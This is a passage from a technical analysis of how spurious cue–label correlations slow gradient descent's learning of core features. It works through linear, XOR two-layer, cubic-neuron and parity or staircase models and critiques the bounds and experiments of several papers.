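For exponential loss, F(x) = log(1 + x). The majority margin is log(1 + 2pt), the minority margin is log(1 + 2qt), and the core weight is half their sum:

a = ½[log(1 + 2pt) + log(1 + 2qt)].

Nagarajan and colleagues derive the same expressions in Theorem 5 of their appendix. Their printed proof has some slips, none of which affects these expressions. It writes the rate of the minority margin with the exponent of the majority margin. It later drops the factor ½ from both weights, but this factor cancels in the ratio they want. One inequality in the proof of their lower bound also fails once t exceeds 1/(4pq).

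Logistic loss gives an equation instead of a formula. The majority margin satisfies u + e^u = 1 + 2pt, and the minority margin satisfies v + e^v = 1 + 2qt. Solving these numerically gives nearly the same pattern as exponential loss:

| p | Core weight 3, exponential | Minority margin 1, exponential | Core weight 3, logistic | Minority margin 1, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 1.7 | 22 | 2.7 |
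| 0.9 | 31 | 8.6 | 37 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 79 | 86 | 96 | 136 |
| 0.999 | 154 | 859 | 173 | 1,359 |
| 1 | 201 | never | 204 | never |

As q approaches 0, the time for the core weight to reach 3 levels off, but the time for the minority margin to reach 1 diverges as 1/q. Under exponential loss, the minority margin reaches 1 at time (e − 1)/(2q), or about 0.86/q. Nagarajan and colleagues used logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.001 in their four-point experiment, so at p = 0.99 the minority margin would need about 136,000 steps to reach 1.

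At p = 0.999 and t = 154 under exponential loss, the core weight has reached 3 and the cue weight 2.73. The margin is therefore 5.73 on the majority but only 0.27 on the minority. By the first measure the classifier has learned the core feature, yet a small change to the input could still flip its answer on a cow standing on sand.

Under these losses, the majority can push the core weight past any threshold because F grows without limit, so there is no dividing line as there is with squared loss. The height of the plateau still depends strongly on the threshold. Under exponential loss, the time to reach a core weight K is e^K − 1 with no correlation and (e^(2K) − 1)/2 at p = 1. The largest possible delay is therefore a factor of (e^K + 1)/2, which is 10.5 for K = 3 and 75 for K = 5.

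The plateau also depends on the two features having the same scale. When the cue's scale is very large, the core weight under exponential loss is log(1 + 2√(pq)·t). The time to reach a core weight of 3 is then 96 at p = 0.99 and 302 at p = 0.999, and it keeps growing in proportion to 1/√q as p approaches 1. With a finite scale B, the time plateaus again, but at a very high value. Doubling the cue's scale raises the time at p = 1 from 201 to about 650,000.

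At p = 1 with equal scales, weights that start at zero both equal ½·log(1 + 2t) under exponential loss, so the minority margin, a − b, stays at zero. With other starting weights, the margin keeps its initial value because no training example changes a − b. Whether the classifier correctly labels a cow on sand therefore depends on its starting weights.

The expression log(1 + 2qt) also arises without spurious cues. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) analyses a problem with several classes, where all examples of a class have the same input and different classes have different inputs. The gradient-descent solution depends on time through 1 + cπt, where c is the number of classes and π is the frequency of the class. With two classes and π = q, this is 1 + 2qt. In the two-feature model, gradient descent raises the minority margin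 much as it would fit a rare class.

### The ratio of cue to core

Nagarajan and colleagues measure learning by the ratio b/a, the cue's contribution to the output divided by the core feature's. If the cue's values are k times as large at test time as in training, the classifier gets minority examples right only when b/a is below 1/k.

Under exponential loss, the exact ratio is

b/a = [log(1 + 2pt) − log(1 + 2qt)] / [log(1 + 2pt) + log(1 + 2qt)].

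It starts at 2p − 1, the correlation between cue and label, and falls towards zero for any p below 1. The time to bring it down to ½ is 6.9 at p = 0.9, 421 at p = 0.99 and about 15,000 at p = 0.999. For a small target ε, the time is approximately

(p/q)^(1/(2ε)) / (2√(pq)).

Near p = 1, the time needed to bring the ratio down to a target ε grows as q^(−(½ + 1/(2ε))). The exponent is −1.5 for a target of ½ and −5.5 for a target of 0.1, so this time diverges much faster than the time for the minority margin. Reaching 0.1 takes about 98,000 units of time at p = 0.9 and about 48 billion at p = 0.99.

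Theorem 5 bounds the ratio from above by log(p/q)/log(1 + 2t). At p = 0.99, this bound implies that the ratio falls to ½ by time 4,900, which is nearly twelve times the exact time. Theorem 6 gives the corresponding bound for logistic loss, but the fraction inside the logarithm is printed upside down. Even after correction, the bound fails late in training when p is above about 0.93.

### Nagarajan and colleagues' general theorem

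Their Theorem 2 extends the analysis to multidimensional core features. It covers every task that meets the five constraints for easy-to-learn tasks, provided that the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority examples. This condition rules out geometric skew, where even the max-margin classifier relies on the cue. It leaves statistical skew, their name for a correlation that slows the approach to a cue-free solution without changing that solution.

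For continuous-time gradient descent on exponential loss, the informal theorem says that the ratio of cue output to core output lies between two bounds, up to constant factors:

- lower bound: log[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / log t
- upper bound: log[p/(1 − p)] / log t

Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5. Setting the upper bound equal to ε and solving for t gives a time of order (p/(1 − p))^(1/ε) to bring the ratio below ε. The theorem leaves out a constant that would multiply the exponent, so this expression indicates the form of the growth but not actual times.

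The 1/log t rate comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), who proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on logistic regression converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier, but only logarithmically. Their result holds for any separable dataset and does not explain why a stronger correlation makes convergence slower, so the dependence on p comes from later work by Nagarajan and colleagues.

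Only the upper bound depends on p in the way they describe, through a factor that rises from zero to infinity as p goes from 0.5 to 1. The numerator of the lower bound rises only to log 2, about 0.69, as p approaches 1. The full version of the theorem in their appendix replaces the 1s in the lower bound with a constant c that depends on the scale of the cue and the largest margin in the data. On the four points with B = 1, c is 2 and the limit is log 1.5, about 0.41. Both bounds would still hold if the learning time leveled off as p approached 1, so the informal theorem alone does not prove that the delay diverges. The exact solution does prove it for the four-point task.

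The lower bound is loose because of one step in the proof. The push on the cue weight is proportional to the average of e^(−core margin). To avoid overestimating this push, the proof allows the core margin to grow as fast as 2M·log(1 + t), where M is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example. The push then shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + t)² and adds up to a finite total. On the four points, the average shrinks only as 1/t late in training, so its total grows without bound. The cue weight therefore gets arbitrarily close to its limit of ½·log(p/q), which diverges as p approaches 1.

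The requirement of no geometric skew excludes many realistic datasets. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) trained a linear model with 300 input dimensions on 1,000 examples, with a core feature that predicted the label perfectly and a cue that predicted it 90% of the time. After 50,000 epochs, the model got fewer than half of the test examples right, and the paper attributes this to the max-margin solution itself.

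### Why the cue enters early and fades slowly

At the start of training, every example has the same residual, so the first update to each feature's weight is proportional to that feature's correlation with the label. The correlation is 1 for the core feature and 2p − 1 for the cue. At p = 0.99, the first step gives the cue 98% as much weight as the core feature, even though the cue is unnecessary. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as a misstep in which gradient descent absorbs the spurious correlation.

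The loss determines what happens next. Under squared loss at p = 0.99, the cue weight peaks at 0.47 when t is about 2.3, then decays at a rate of 2q = 0.02 and falls to 0.05 at t = 115. The decay is slow because the majority has almost no residual left, and the minority, which still has a large one, makes up only 1% of the data.

Under exponential loss, gradient descent never removes the cue weight at all. The push on b is the majority's contribution minus the minority's, which works out as

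p/(1 + 2pt) − q/(1 + 2qt) = (2p − 1)/[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2qt)].

This is positive at every t, so b keeps rising towards ½·log(p/q). At p = 0.99, b reaches 1.96 by t = 50, and its limit is 2.30. The cue's share falls only because the core weight keeps growing.

The core weight grows slowly late in training. Each group's contribution approaches 1/(2t), so the weight rises at the rate 1/t. Doubling the training time adds only log 2 to the core weight, so doubling a large core weight requires roughly squaring the training time. At p = 0.99, the ratio b/a is 0.66 at t = 100, 0.43 at t = 1,000, 0.30 at t = 10,000 and 0.19 at t = 1,000,000. On a plot with a linear time axis, the ratio appears to stop falling, which accounts for the apparent plateaus that Nagarajan and colleagues saw in their four-point experiment.

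### How the update rule changes the answer

These times apply to plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. A larger learning rate does not remove the slow convergence. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that the 1/log t rate also holds for large constant steps under logistic loss, and shows that gradient descent can diverge under exponential loss.

Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks improves the convergence rate of linear models with exponential loss from 1/log t to log(t)/√t. In the four-point model with exponential loss, the core weight grows at a rate equal to the average loss, so dividing each step by the current loss makes the weight grow at a constant rate of 1 for every p. The minority margin then reaches 1 after 1.0, 1.9,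 3.1 and 4.2 units of rescaled time at p = 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The delay still diverges, but only as ½·log(1/q).

Sign descent, an idealised version of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves at the same speed. Under squared loss with equal scales, the core weight equals t until it reaches 1, for every p below 1. The cue weight rises with it for just under half a unit of time, then falls to zero at t = 1. The delay disappears because the minority examples only have to determine the sign of the gradient. Newton's method, which rescales the gradient by the curvature of the loss, never gives the cue any weight.

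Noise from small batches could undo much of this, because many of them contain no minority examples. In those batches, the gradients for the core feature and the cue are identical, so sign descent moves both weights the same way.

*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) compares idealised optimisers on much more general losses, when nobody knows which examples belong to the minority. The paper bounds the time until an update could first help some possible minority while harming the majority. The bound depends on the minority's amplitude ψ, which is roughly its share of the data multiplied by how sharply its gradients vary. The bound grows as 1/ψ² for gradient descent, 1/ψ for sign descent and log(1/ψ) for Newton's method.

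These are worst-case bounds on the time to reach an early marker of minority learning. In the four-point model with squared loss, gradient descent reaches the marker after a time of order log(1/q), long before the minority margin approaches 1. Lezane and colleagues note that comparing upper bounds does not prove that sign descent always reaches it first.

Linear regression experiments on two real datasets measured the marker directly while varying the size of the minority group. The bounds suggest that the ratio of gradient descent's time to sign descent's should grow as 1/ψ, an exponent of −1. The fitted exponent was −0.90 on one dataset and −0.37 on the other, so sign descent's advantage grew with the imbalance on both datasets, but much less than predicted on the second.

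## Two-layer networks that must discover a nonlinear core feature

The linear models receive the core feature as an input, so its weight starts growing at the first step, even from zero. A network that classifies photographs receives pixels and has to construct the animal's shape from them. Its starting weights represent the core feature only weakly, and the gradient that strengthens this representation is proportional to its current strength. The representation therefore grows exponentially, and a smaller gradient lengthens the whole growth phase.

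If the core component of the weights has size w and grows at the rate r·w, it takes time log(W/w₀)/r to grow from w₀ to W. Growing from 0.001 to 1, for example, takes 6.9/r. Multiplying r by the slow-down factor 4pq multiplies this time by 1/(4pq). In the equal-scale linear model, the majority raises the core weight substantially while the cue's weight is still growing. A two-layer network, by contrast, can fit the cue before the core component has grown noticeably. In that case, nearly all of the core feature's growth happens at the reduced rate.

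### Learning XOR without a cue

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the simplest core feature that behaves this way. The input is a string of d random bits, each coded as ±1, and the label is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither bit alone carries any information about the label.

The two-layer network multiplies each ReLU neuron's output by an output weight and adds up the results. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the core component is the part of its input weights that responds to the difference between the first two bits. At the start, the input weights have total length θ spread over d directions, so the core component is only about θ/√d.

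The two patterns with label +1, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), shift the neuron's weighted sum by equal amounts in opposite directions. The two patterns' contributions to the core component's gradient cancel if the remaining bits keep the neuron active for both, and are zero if the neuron is inactive for both. A net gradient comes only from inputs where the first two bits decide whether the neuron is active, and the share of such inputs is proportional to the core component.

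While the network's output is still small, LaBonte and Muthukumar's gradient formula implies a growth rate r of about 0.4 per unit of continuous time. They use twice the logistic loss, which doubles every gradient. With d = 100 and θ = 0.01, the core component starts near 0.001 and would reach 1 after roughly 350 steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on both layers learns XOR from about d fresh examples, times a power of log d. Training takes at most C·log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate and C is a constant. The logarithm reflects the exponential growth from a small start. Kernel methods, which use fixed features, need on the order of d² examples.

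### Three phases of learning with a cue

LaBonte and Muthukumar kept this task and network but made the third bit a cue that equals the label with probability p. Unlike the XOR bits, the cue correlates with the label on its own, so it gives every neuron a gradient that does not depend on the neuron's existing cue weight. Early in training, this gradient is about p − ½ times the neuron's output weight, which starts at size θ. The size θ is √d times the typical starting size of the core component, which gives the cue a head start.

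**Phase Ia** lasts about √(log d)/(η√d) steps. In half of the neurons, the random cue weight and the output weight start with opposite signs, so the neuron responds to the cue in the wrong direction. The gradient quickly corrects this. With d = 100, θ = 0.01, η = 0.05 and p = 0.9, a typical starting cue weight is 0.001 and changes by 0.0002 per step, so it crosses zero after about five steps.

Phase Ib lasts about log(log d)/η steps. Once the output weight and the cue weight have the same sign, each speeds up the other's growth, so both grow geometrically. By the end of this phase, the cue dominates every neuron and the network's prediction equals the cue on almost every input. The core component grows only by a factor that is a power of log d.

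**Phase II** lasts about [log d/log(log d) + log(1/θ)]/η steps, which is most of the run. The network's output now has typical size M, giving a margin of about M on majority examples and −M on minority examples. As M grows, the majority residuals shrink and the cue's growth slows. LaBonte and Muthukumar bound the core component's growth rate by a multiple of e^(−M) times the square of the largest cue weight. The core component can therefore grow by at most another power of log d over the whole phase, far too little to make up the initial factor of √d.

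In the proof, M must keep increasing until it is about log(log d). The majority residual is then about 1/log d. It must still exceed q, or the minority would stop the cue's growth earlier, so the proof assumes that q is far below 1/log d. Phase I does not need this assumption and also covers a constant q.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 3.2 combines the phases. It assumes that

- q is far below 1/log d,
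- the learning rate is far below 1/(log d)³,
- the width is well above (log d)⁵ but at most polynomial in d,
- the starting weights are small, and
- each batch contains far more than d·(log d)⁶/θ² fresh examples.

Then, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the network reaches a majority accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) and a minority accuracy of at most d^(−C) after T steps. The number of steps T is of order

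- log d/(η·log(log d)) if θ is one over a power of log d, and
- log d/η if θ is one over a power of d.

This result shows that the network fails at about the number of samples that would be enough to learn XOR alone. The analysis ends at step T and places no upper limit on the learning time, so the network could still succeed later. The guarantee is the same for every q in the permitted range, so it does not show how the delay depends on q.

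The match with Glasgow's sample budget is approximate. When θ is one over a power of log d, T is shorter than Glasgow's limit by a factor of log(log d). When θ is much smaller, the small initialization slows XOR learning further, as LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge. Hidden constants also matter because the core component grows exponentially, so a constant factor in time can determine whether it is negligible or dominant. The theorem therefore does not establish that an identical network without the cue would have learned XOR by step T.

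The requirement on q is also strict. The value of 1/log d is 0.22 for d = 100 input bits and still 0.07 for d = 1,000,000. As d grows, q has to shrink towards zero, whereas a dataset with 1% minority examples has a fixed q.

### The crossing time at a fixed minority fraction

If q stays fixed while d grows, M settles at the log-odds from the linear calculation, γ* = log((1 − q)/q), and the core component can keep growing exponentially.

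LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the remaining time with their idealised single neuron, whose output weight always equals its cue weight in size. At equilibrium, both are √γ*, so their product gives the required margin of γ*. Lemma 5.1 starts from this equilibrium with a small core weight w₀ and ignores the effect of the growing core weight on the margins. The core weight then grows at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q)·γ*

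and catches up with the cue weight at time

τ* = log(√γ*/w₀)/R.

Beyond this crossing, the neuron classifies minority examples correctly. Dividing τ* by the learning rate gives the number of steps. The following values use w₀ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05:

| q | Cue margin at equilibrium, γ* | Growth rate, R | Steps to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 5,300 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 660 |
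| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.091 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 | 11,400 |

The crossing time grows by a factor of 4.6 when the fraction of minority examples, q, falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and by a factor of 6.8 when q falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If the delay were proportional to 1/q, it would grow tenfold each time. The increases are smaller because the growth rate includes the factor γ*, which reflects the larger output weight that a more reliable cue produces. For small q, the crossing time grows roughly as 1/(q·log(1/q)), so it still diverges as q approaches zero, but slightly more slowly than 1/q.

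The formula fails as q approaches 0.5. The cue becomes uninformative and XOR should be easiest to learn, but γ* and R both go to zero and the crossing time diverges. At q = 0.49, it is three times as long as at q = 0.01. The crossing time diverges because the model ties the output weight entirely to the cue weight, so a neuron with no cue weight has no output weight and cannot learn. In a real network, the output weight stays comparable in size to the neuron's whole input weight vector, including the core component and the noise weights, and Glasgow's theorem guarantees that the network learns XOR at q = 0.5. The table is therefore useful only for comparing values of q up to about 0.1.

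### What the idealised neuron leaves out

No one has proved that this crossing time holds for a full network. LaBonte and Muthukumar justify each equation with a statement from their Phase II analysis but drop constant factors, so the step counts in the table are less reliable than the trend. The trend depends on the assumed growth law, which they have proved only as an upper bound. They expect a full analysis to need new techniques, possibly one that follows the distribution of neurons in an infinitely wide network.

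The core weight is tiny for most of the run, so ignoring it causes little error during that time. Near the crossing, the growing core weight lowers both the cue weight and the residuals. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this effect changes the crossing time by an amount that depends on q but not on w₀.

Starting from equilibrium is a larger simplification at small q. They estimate that the cue needs an additional log(√γ*/w_cue)/(½ − q) steps to reach equilibrium, where w_cue is its weight at the end of Phase I. If w_cue is 0.01, this adds 220 to 250 steps for the three smallest values of q in the table. They treat the core weight as changing only by a constant factor during this time, but the constant depends on q. If we ignore the core weight's effect on the margins, their equations imply that the core weight grows by at least √((1 − q)/q) as the cue approaches equilibrium, a factor of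 3 at q = 0.1 and 32 at q = 0.001. Including this growth reduces the crossing time at q = 0.001 from 11,400 to roughly 7,000 steps.

The same equations give an odd result when there are no minority examples (q = 0). If the cue weight starts near zero, the core weight equals w₀ times the exponential of half the squared cue weight, so it must eventually overtake the cue weight, even though no training example favours one feature over the other. With w₀ = 0.001, this would take trillions of steps, so it has no practical importance, but it suggests that the assumed growth law overstates how fast the core weight grows when the cue is strong.

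The scaling depends most on the assumption that one neuron carries both features. Like the specialised ReLU neurons described earlier, a neuron with a large cue weight gets little gradient from the XOR bits. If other neurons learn XOR, they do not benefit from the cue's large output weight. Their growth rate would be about 0.4 × 4q(1 − q), by the residual calculation of Qiu and colleagues. Growing from 0.001 to the same thresholds √γ* would then take about 1,000 steps at q = 0.1, 9,700 at q = 0.01 and 99,000 at q = 0.001, which restores the 1/q law.

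According to the Phase I analysis, the cue dominates every neuron early in training, so some neurons would have to lose their cue weight before they could specialise in XOR. Neither estimate includes the time this takes.

### What the simulations show

LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks with 10 neurons on 100-bit inputs, using batches of 5,000 fresh examples, a learning rate of 0.05 and θ = 0.01. In a run with q = 0.1 that illustrates the three phases, the cue weights grew exponentially at first and then more slowly, while the core components stayed strongly suppressed.

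At larger values of q, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The network's neurons split into groups, and those with large core components were the ones with small cue weights. More neurons joined the core group as q increased, but the cue did not disappear even at large q.

The split is evidence against the shared neuron in Lemma 5.1 and therefore against the logarithmic factor in its growth rate. Step 500 is of the same order as the crossing times in the upper part of the table, but this is a weak test because it does not distinguish a delay of 1/q from one of 1/(q·log(1/q)). Telling them apart would require long runs to measure crossing times at several small values of q. At q = 0.001, even the formula's 11,400 steps would use 57 million examples, and each batch would contain only about five minority examples.

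In these simulations, the cue weights also rose and then fell geometrically. LaBonte and Muthukumar attribute this to the cue overshooting its equilibrium. By the first part of Lemma 5.1, however, the cue approaches equilibrium monotonically when there is no core feature. The fall could instead come from the growing core feature, which takes over part of the margin and lowers the cue's best weight, as in the linear calculation.

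A second set of runs with 50 neurons measured the average margin of each group. The minority margin was strongly negative at small q, but at larger q the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The margins of the two groups were then no longer equal and opposite, so the central approximation of the Phase II proof does not apply in this case.

All of these results concern two-layer networks, Boolean inputs, one cue, one core feature and data that never repeat.

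### A network with cubic neurons

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a different two-layer model, which shows more clearly how the strengths of the two features affect learning. Each input consists of three patches in random order. One contains the core feature, with strength β_c and the sign of the label. Another contains the cue, with strength β_s and a sign that matches the label on a fraction p of the training examples. The third contains random noise. Each neuron applies the same weights to every patch, cubes the results and adds them up. The output weights are fixed.

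Here the core feature is a single direction in the input, so the network does not have to combine bits as in XOR. The nonlinearity comes from the neurons' cubic activation. Its derivative is proportional to a square, so the gradient for each feature is proportional to the square of the neuron's current weight on that feature.

Theorem 2.2 describes full-batch gradient descent on logistic loss until the network has learned the cue. Let x be a neuron's weight on one of the features. In each step, x increases by η·A·x², with the following limits on A, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

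| Feature | Lower limit on A | Upper limit on A |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | β_s³(2p − 1) | β_s³p |
| Core feature | β_c³p | β_c³ |

After about 1/(η·β_s³·σ₀) steps, where σ₀ is the scale of the starting weights, some neuron has a large weight on the cue. Every neuron's weight on the core feature is still of order σ₀, so the network classifies majority examples correctly and minority examples incorrectly.

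This growth is faster than exponential. In continuous time with η = 1, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − A·x₀·t), which diverges at t = 1/(A·x₀). If both features start at the same size and the core feature's coefficient is half the cue's, the core weight has only doubled by the time the cue weight diverges. A moderate difference in coefficients can therefore leave the core weight near its initial size while the cue weight becomes very large.

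By comparing the cue's lower limit with the core feature's upper limit, Deng and colleagues conclude that the network learns the cue first if

β_c³ < β_s³(2p − 1).

The condition depends on the cubes of the two strengths, but on the agreement rate p only through 2p − 1. If the core feature has 90% of the cue's strength, p must exceed 0.86; if it has half, p only has to exceed 0.56. If the core feature is stronger than the cue, the network is expected to learn it first even when the groups are imbalanced.

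The proof covers only some of the cases that satisfy this condition. It assumes that β_c³ shrinks to zero as the input dimension grows, while β_s³(2p − 1) stays constant, so the core feature must be far weaker than the cue. The condition also omits constant and logarithmic factors, which makes the exact boundary uncertain when the two sides are close.

The theorem also contains no delay that grows without bound as p approaches 1. The factor 2p − 1 is 0.8 at p = 0.9 and 0.998 at p = 0.999, so the cue's growth rate changes little. The core feature's coefficient stays between β_c³p and β_c³ because most residuals remain large until the network has learned the cue. The theorem covers training only until the residuals shrink, which is when the slow-down begins.

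In the exact update in their appendix, the core feature's coefficient is proportional to the average residual. If the cue reaches the log-odds while the core weight is still small, the slow-down factor applies, and the core feature takes 1/(4pq) times as long to grow. This estimate has no logarithmic correction because the output weights are fixed. It assumes that the network does not first fit the minority examples through their noise patches, which it could do because the training set is finite.

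Deng and colleagues tested their theory on 10,000 synthetic examples with p = 0.98, β_c = 0.2 and β_s = 1. The network trained by gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 97.7% overall but 0% on the worst group. When they swapped the values of β_c and β_s and kept p at 0.98, the network learned the core feature.

They trained every model until convergence, but the 0% may mean that training stopped before the network had time to learn the core feature. By the estimate above, the core feature would grow about 120 times more slowly than the cue at these strengths, even with all residuals at ½, and the fitted cue would slow it by a further factor of 13. Learning the core feature would then take roughly 1,500 times as long as learning the cue, and the training loss could appear to have converged long before that.

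Changing the order in which the network sees the data can remove this disadvantage. Deng and colleagues first trained on a small subset with equal numbers of majority and minority examples, where the two groups' gradients for the cue cancel at the start. They then added the remaining data gradually, using gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into each update. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, compared with 74% when they added all the remaining data at once. By the time they added the imbalanced data, the core feature had already grown from almost nothing.

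## Delays measured in trained networks

Qiu and colleagues measured the delay by training networks at several agreement rates and counting the epochs until each network's predictions followed the core feature. They could also set the cue's difficulty separately from the core feature's, so their experiments show how the delay depends on the cue.

### The data and the two kinds of feature

Each input is a string of bits coded as ±1. One set of bits determines the core feature, another set determines the cue, and the rest are irrelevant. To produce an example, Qiu and colleagues choose the majority group with probability p or the minority group with probability q, then draw a string at random from that group.

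An equivalent way to generate the data is to make a fraction 2q of the examples completely random strings and draw the remaining 2p − 1 at random from the strings on which the two features agree. At p = 0.9, for instance, 20% of the examples are completely random, and the two features agree on half of these by chance. As long as the cue takes both values equally often, the core bits are uniformly distributed at every p, so raising p doesn't change the core task.

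Their first kind of feature is a parity, the product of its bits. The parity of (1, −1, −1, 1) is +1, and flipping any single bit changes it to −1, so knowing only three of the four bits gives no information about the parity.

The other kind is a staircase, which for three bits is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The string (1, −1, 1) gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the output is −1, while (1, 1, −1) gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is +1. The first bit alone matches the output on 75% of strings, so a network can start with x₁ and improve as it finds each further bit.

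A feature's degree is the number of bits in it. Features of higher degree are harder to learn, and training time grows much faster with degree for parities than for staircases. The sum in a staircase of even degree can be zero, and Qiu and colleagues count zero as +1. The degree-14 core staircase in several of their experiments is therefore +1 on about 60% of strings, which leaves the labels slightly unbalanced.

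The network has two layers, with 100 ReLU neurons in the hidden layer. Qiu and colleagues trained it with stochastic gradient descent, using a default learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.5. Each batch contained 64 new examples, so memorizing earlier ones could neither help nor hurt the network's performance. As before, the learning time is the number of epochs until core correlation reaches 0.95.

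### What happened as agreement rose

The learning time changed little until the agreement rate p reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. With an unlimited supply of new minority examples, the networks fitted the core feature perfectly even at p = 0.99, though only after a long delay. Qiu and colleagues report that networks with more layers behaved the same way.

In parity networks with p above 0.9, core correlation also climbed much more slowly than at lower agreement rates once the core feature had begun to emerge. The delay therefore affects the last part of training as well as the long period in which the core feature is too weak to notice.

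Qiu and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on balanced data raised core correlation throughout training, with the largest gains early on. A learning time based on decodability would therefore be shorter than the one they report.

Parity runs differed widely when both the agreement rate and the degree of the cue were high, but staircase runs were consistent. In two of the paper's plots, each learning time comes from 30 runs. An average over 30 runs has a standard error of about 18% of the standard deviation between runs, so small differences between the parity averages are unreliable.

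Exponential growth explains some of this variation. If one network starts with half as much of the core feature as another, it takes (log 2)/r longer to reach the same level, where r is the growth rate. A strong correlation reduces r, which lengthens this gap by the same factor as the learning time. This accounts for the effect of p on the variation but not the effect of the cue's degree.

### Is there a threshold at 0.8?

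Qiu and colleagues describe the steep rise as a threshold and suggest two causes. One is that the cue receives a larger initial gradient than the core feature only if p is high enough. Their Lemma 1 can be used to calculate how high p must be.

The lemma considers a neuron whose weights all start at 1. Such a neuron is active exactly when most of the n input bits are +1, so its gradients depend on how strongly a majority vote of n bits correlates with a product of k of them. Let ξ_k be the size of that correlation, c the degree of the core parity and s the degree of the cue. Compared with an irrelevant bit, the extra gradient is

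- ½(ξ_{c−1} + ξ_{c+1}) for each core bit, and
- (p − ½)(ξ_{s−1} + ξ_{s+1}) for each cue bit.

The plus signs replace minus signs in the lemma, where ξ_k carries a sign that alternates between the terms. The two gradients are equal at

p = ½ + (ξ_{c−1} + ξ_{c+1}) / [2(ξ_{s−1} + ξ_{s+1})].

Qiu and colleagues fixed the total input length at 20 bits when they compared parity cues of different degrees. The lemma requires an odd length, so the following values for a core parity of degree 10 use the lengths on either side:

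| Degree of the cue | Equal gradients at p =, 19 bits | Equal gradients at p =, 21 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

For the degree-4 cue used in several of the parity experiments, the initial gradients of the cue and the core feature are equal just above p = 0.5. With 21 bits, the cue's initial gradient is 12 times the core feature's at p = 0.8 and 20 times at p = 0.99, so the initial gradients don't explain a sudden slowdown in learning at 0.8. The calculation puts the point of equal gradients near 0.8 only when the cue is almost as complex as the core feature.

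The other suggested cause is that the cue is harder for gradient descent to unlearn when p is high. The experiments support part of this idea. At p of about 0.6, the cue became harder to decode from the network as the core feature developed. At high p, it stayed decodable and kept its weights even after long training, including when Qiu and colleagues penalised large weights. Neurons that had specialised in the cue almost always stayed specialised in it, while other neurons learned the core feature.

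However, a network does not need to unlearn the cue to reach a core correlation of 0.95. It only needs a core contribution larger than the cue's. In the small model with logistic loss, if the cue's weight is always at its best value, the core contribution overtakes it at

a = ½·log(2p/q − 1).

This requirement is 0.97 at p = 0.8, 1.4 at p = 0.9 and 2.6 at p = 0.99. The core feature has further to grow when the correlation is strong, which fits the slow final climb of the parity networks above 0.9. But the requirement increases smoothly, so it does not produce a threshold either.

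### A smooth curve with the same shape

The reduced gradient implies a delay factor of 1/(4p(1 − p)). This factor has no threshold, but it grows from only 1.6 at p = 0.8 to 25 at p = 0.99.

On a bar chart tall enough to show the value at 0.99, the increase between 0.5 and 0.8 would take up about 2% of the height, so the chart would look flat and then rise suddenly. If the horizontal axis instead showed q, and both axes were logarithmic, the right-hand part would be almost a straight line.

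The formula would therefore produce the apparent threshold at 0.8, since ordinary variation between runs could hide much of a 60% delay. The shape of the measurements does not confirm the formula, though, because any delay that grows without bound near p = 1 has a flat part and a steep part. For example, the crossing time for the idealised XOR neuron grows roughly as 1/(q·log(1/q)), which would be hard to distinguish from 1/q by eye.

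A stricter test would multiply each measured learning time by 4p(1 − p). The products should be roughly constant if the reduced gradient explains the whole delay, and should jump near p = 0.8 if there is a real threshold. Measurements at p = 0.99 and 0.999 would be the most informative, because the 1/q law predicts that the delay grows almost tenfold between them.

### Easier and harder cues

Qiu and colleagues also kept the core feature fixed and varied the degree of the cue. Simpler cues caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. Their plot of learning time against cue complexity starts with a bar for training without a correlation, and they describe its shape as an inverted U. The pattern was clearer for staircases than for parities.

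The timing of the cue can explain both results. Before the network fits the cue, the core feature grows at its normal rate, and afterwards it grows at 4pq times that rate. Let f be the share of core learning that is complete when the network fits the cue. The total learning time, relative to training without a correlation, is then

f + (1 − f)/(4pq).

An easy cue makes f small, so almost all core learning happens at the reduced rate. With a hard cue, f is close to 1 and only the last part of core learning is slow, but that part can still add a lot of time. If 90% of core learning is complete before the network fits the cue, the total time at p = 0.99 is 3.4 times as long as without a correlation.

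Lemma 1 allows a rough estimate of f for parities. Suppose that each feature's learning time is inversely proportional to its initial gradient. Then f is the core feature's gradient divided by the cue's, and there is no delay when this ratio exceeds 1. For a core parity of degree 10 and 21 input bits, the estimated delays are:

| p | Cue of degree 4 | Cue of degree 6 | Cue of degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
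| 0.7 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | none |
| 0.8 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | none |
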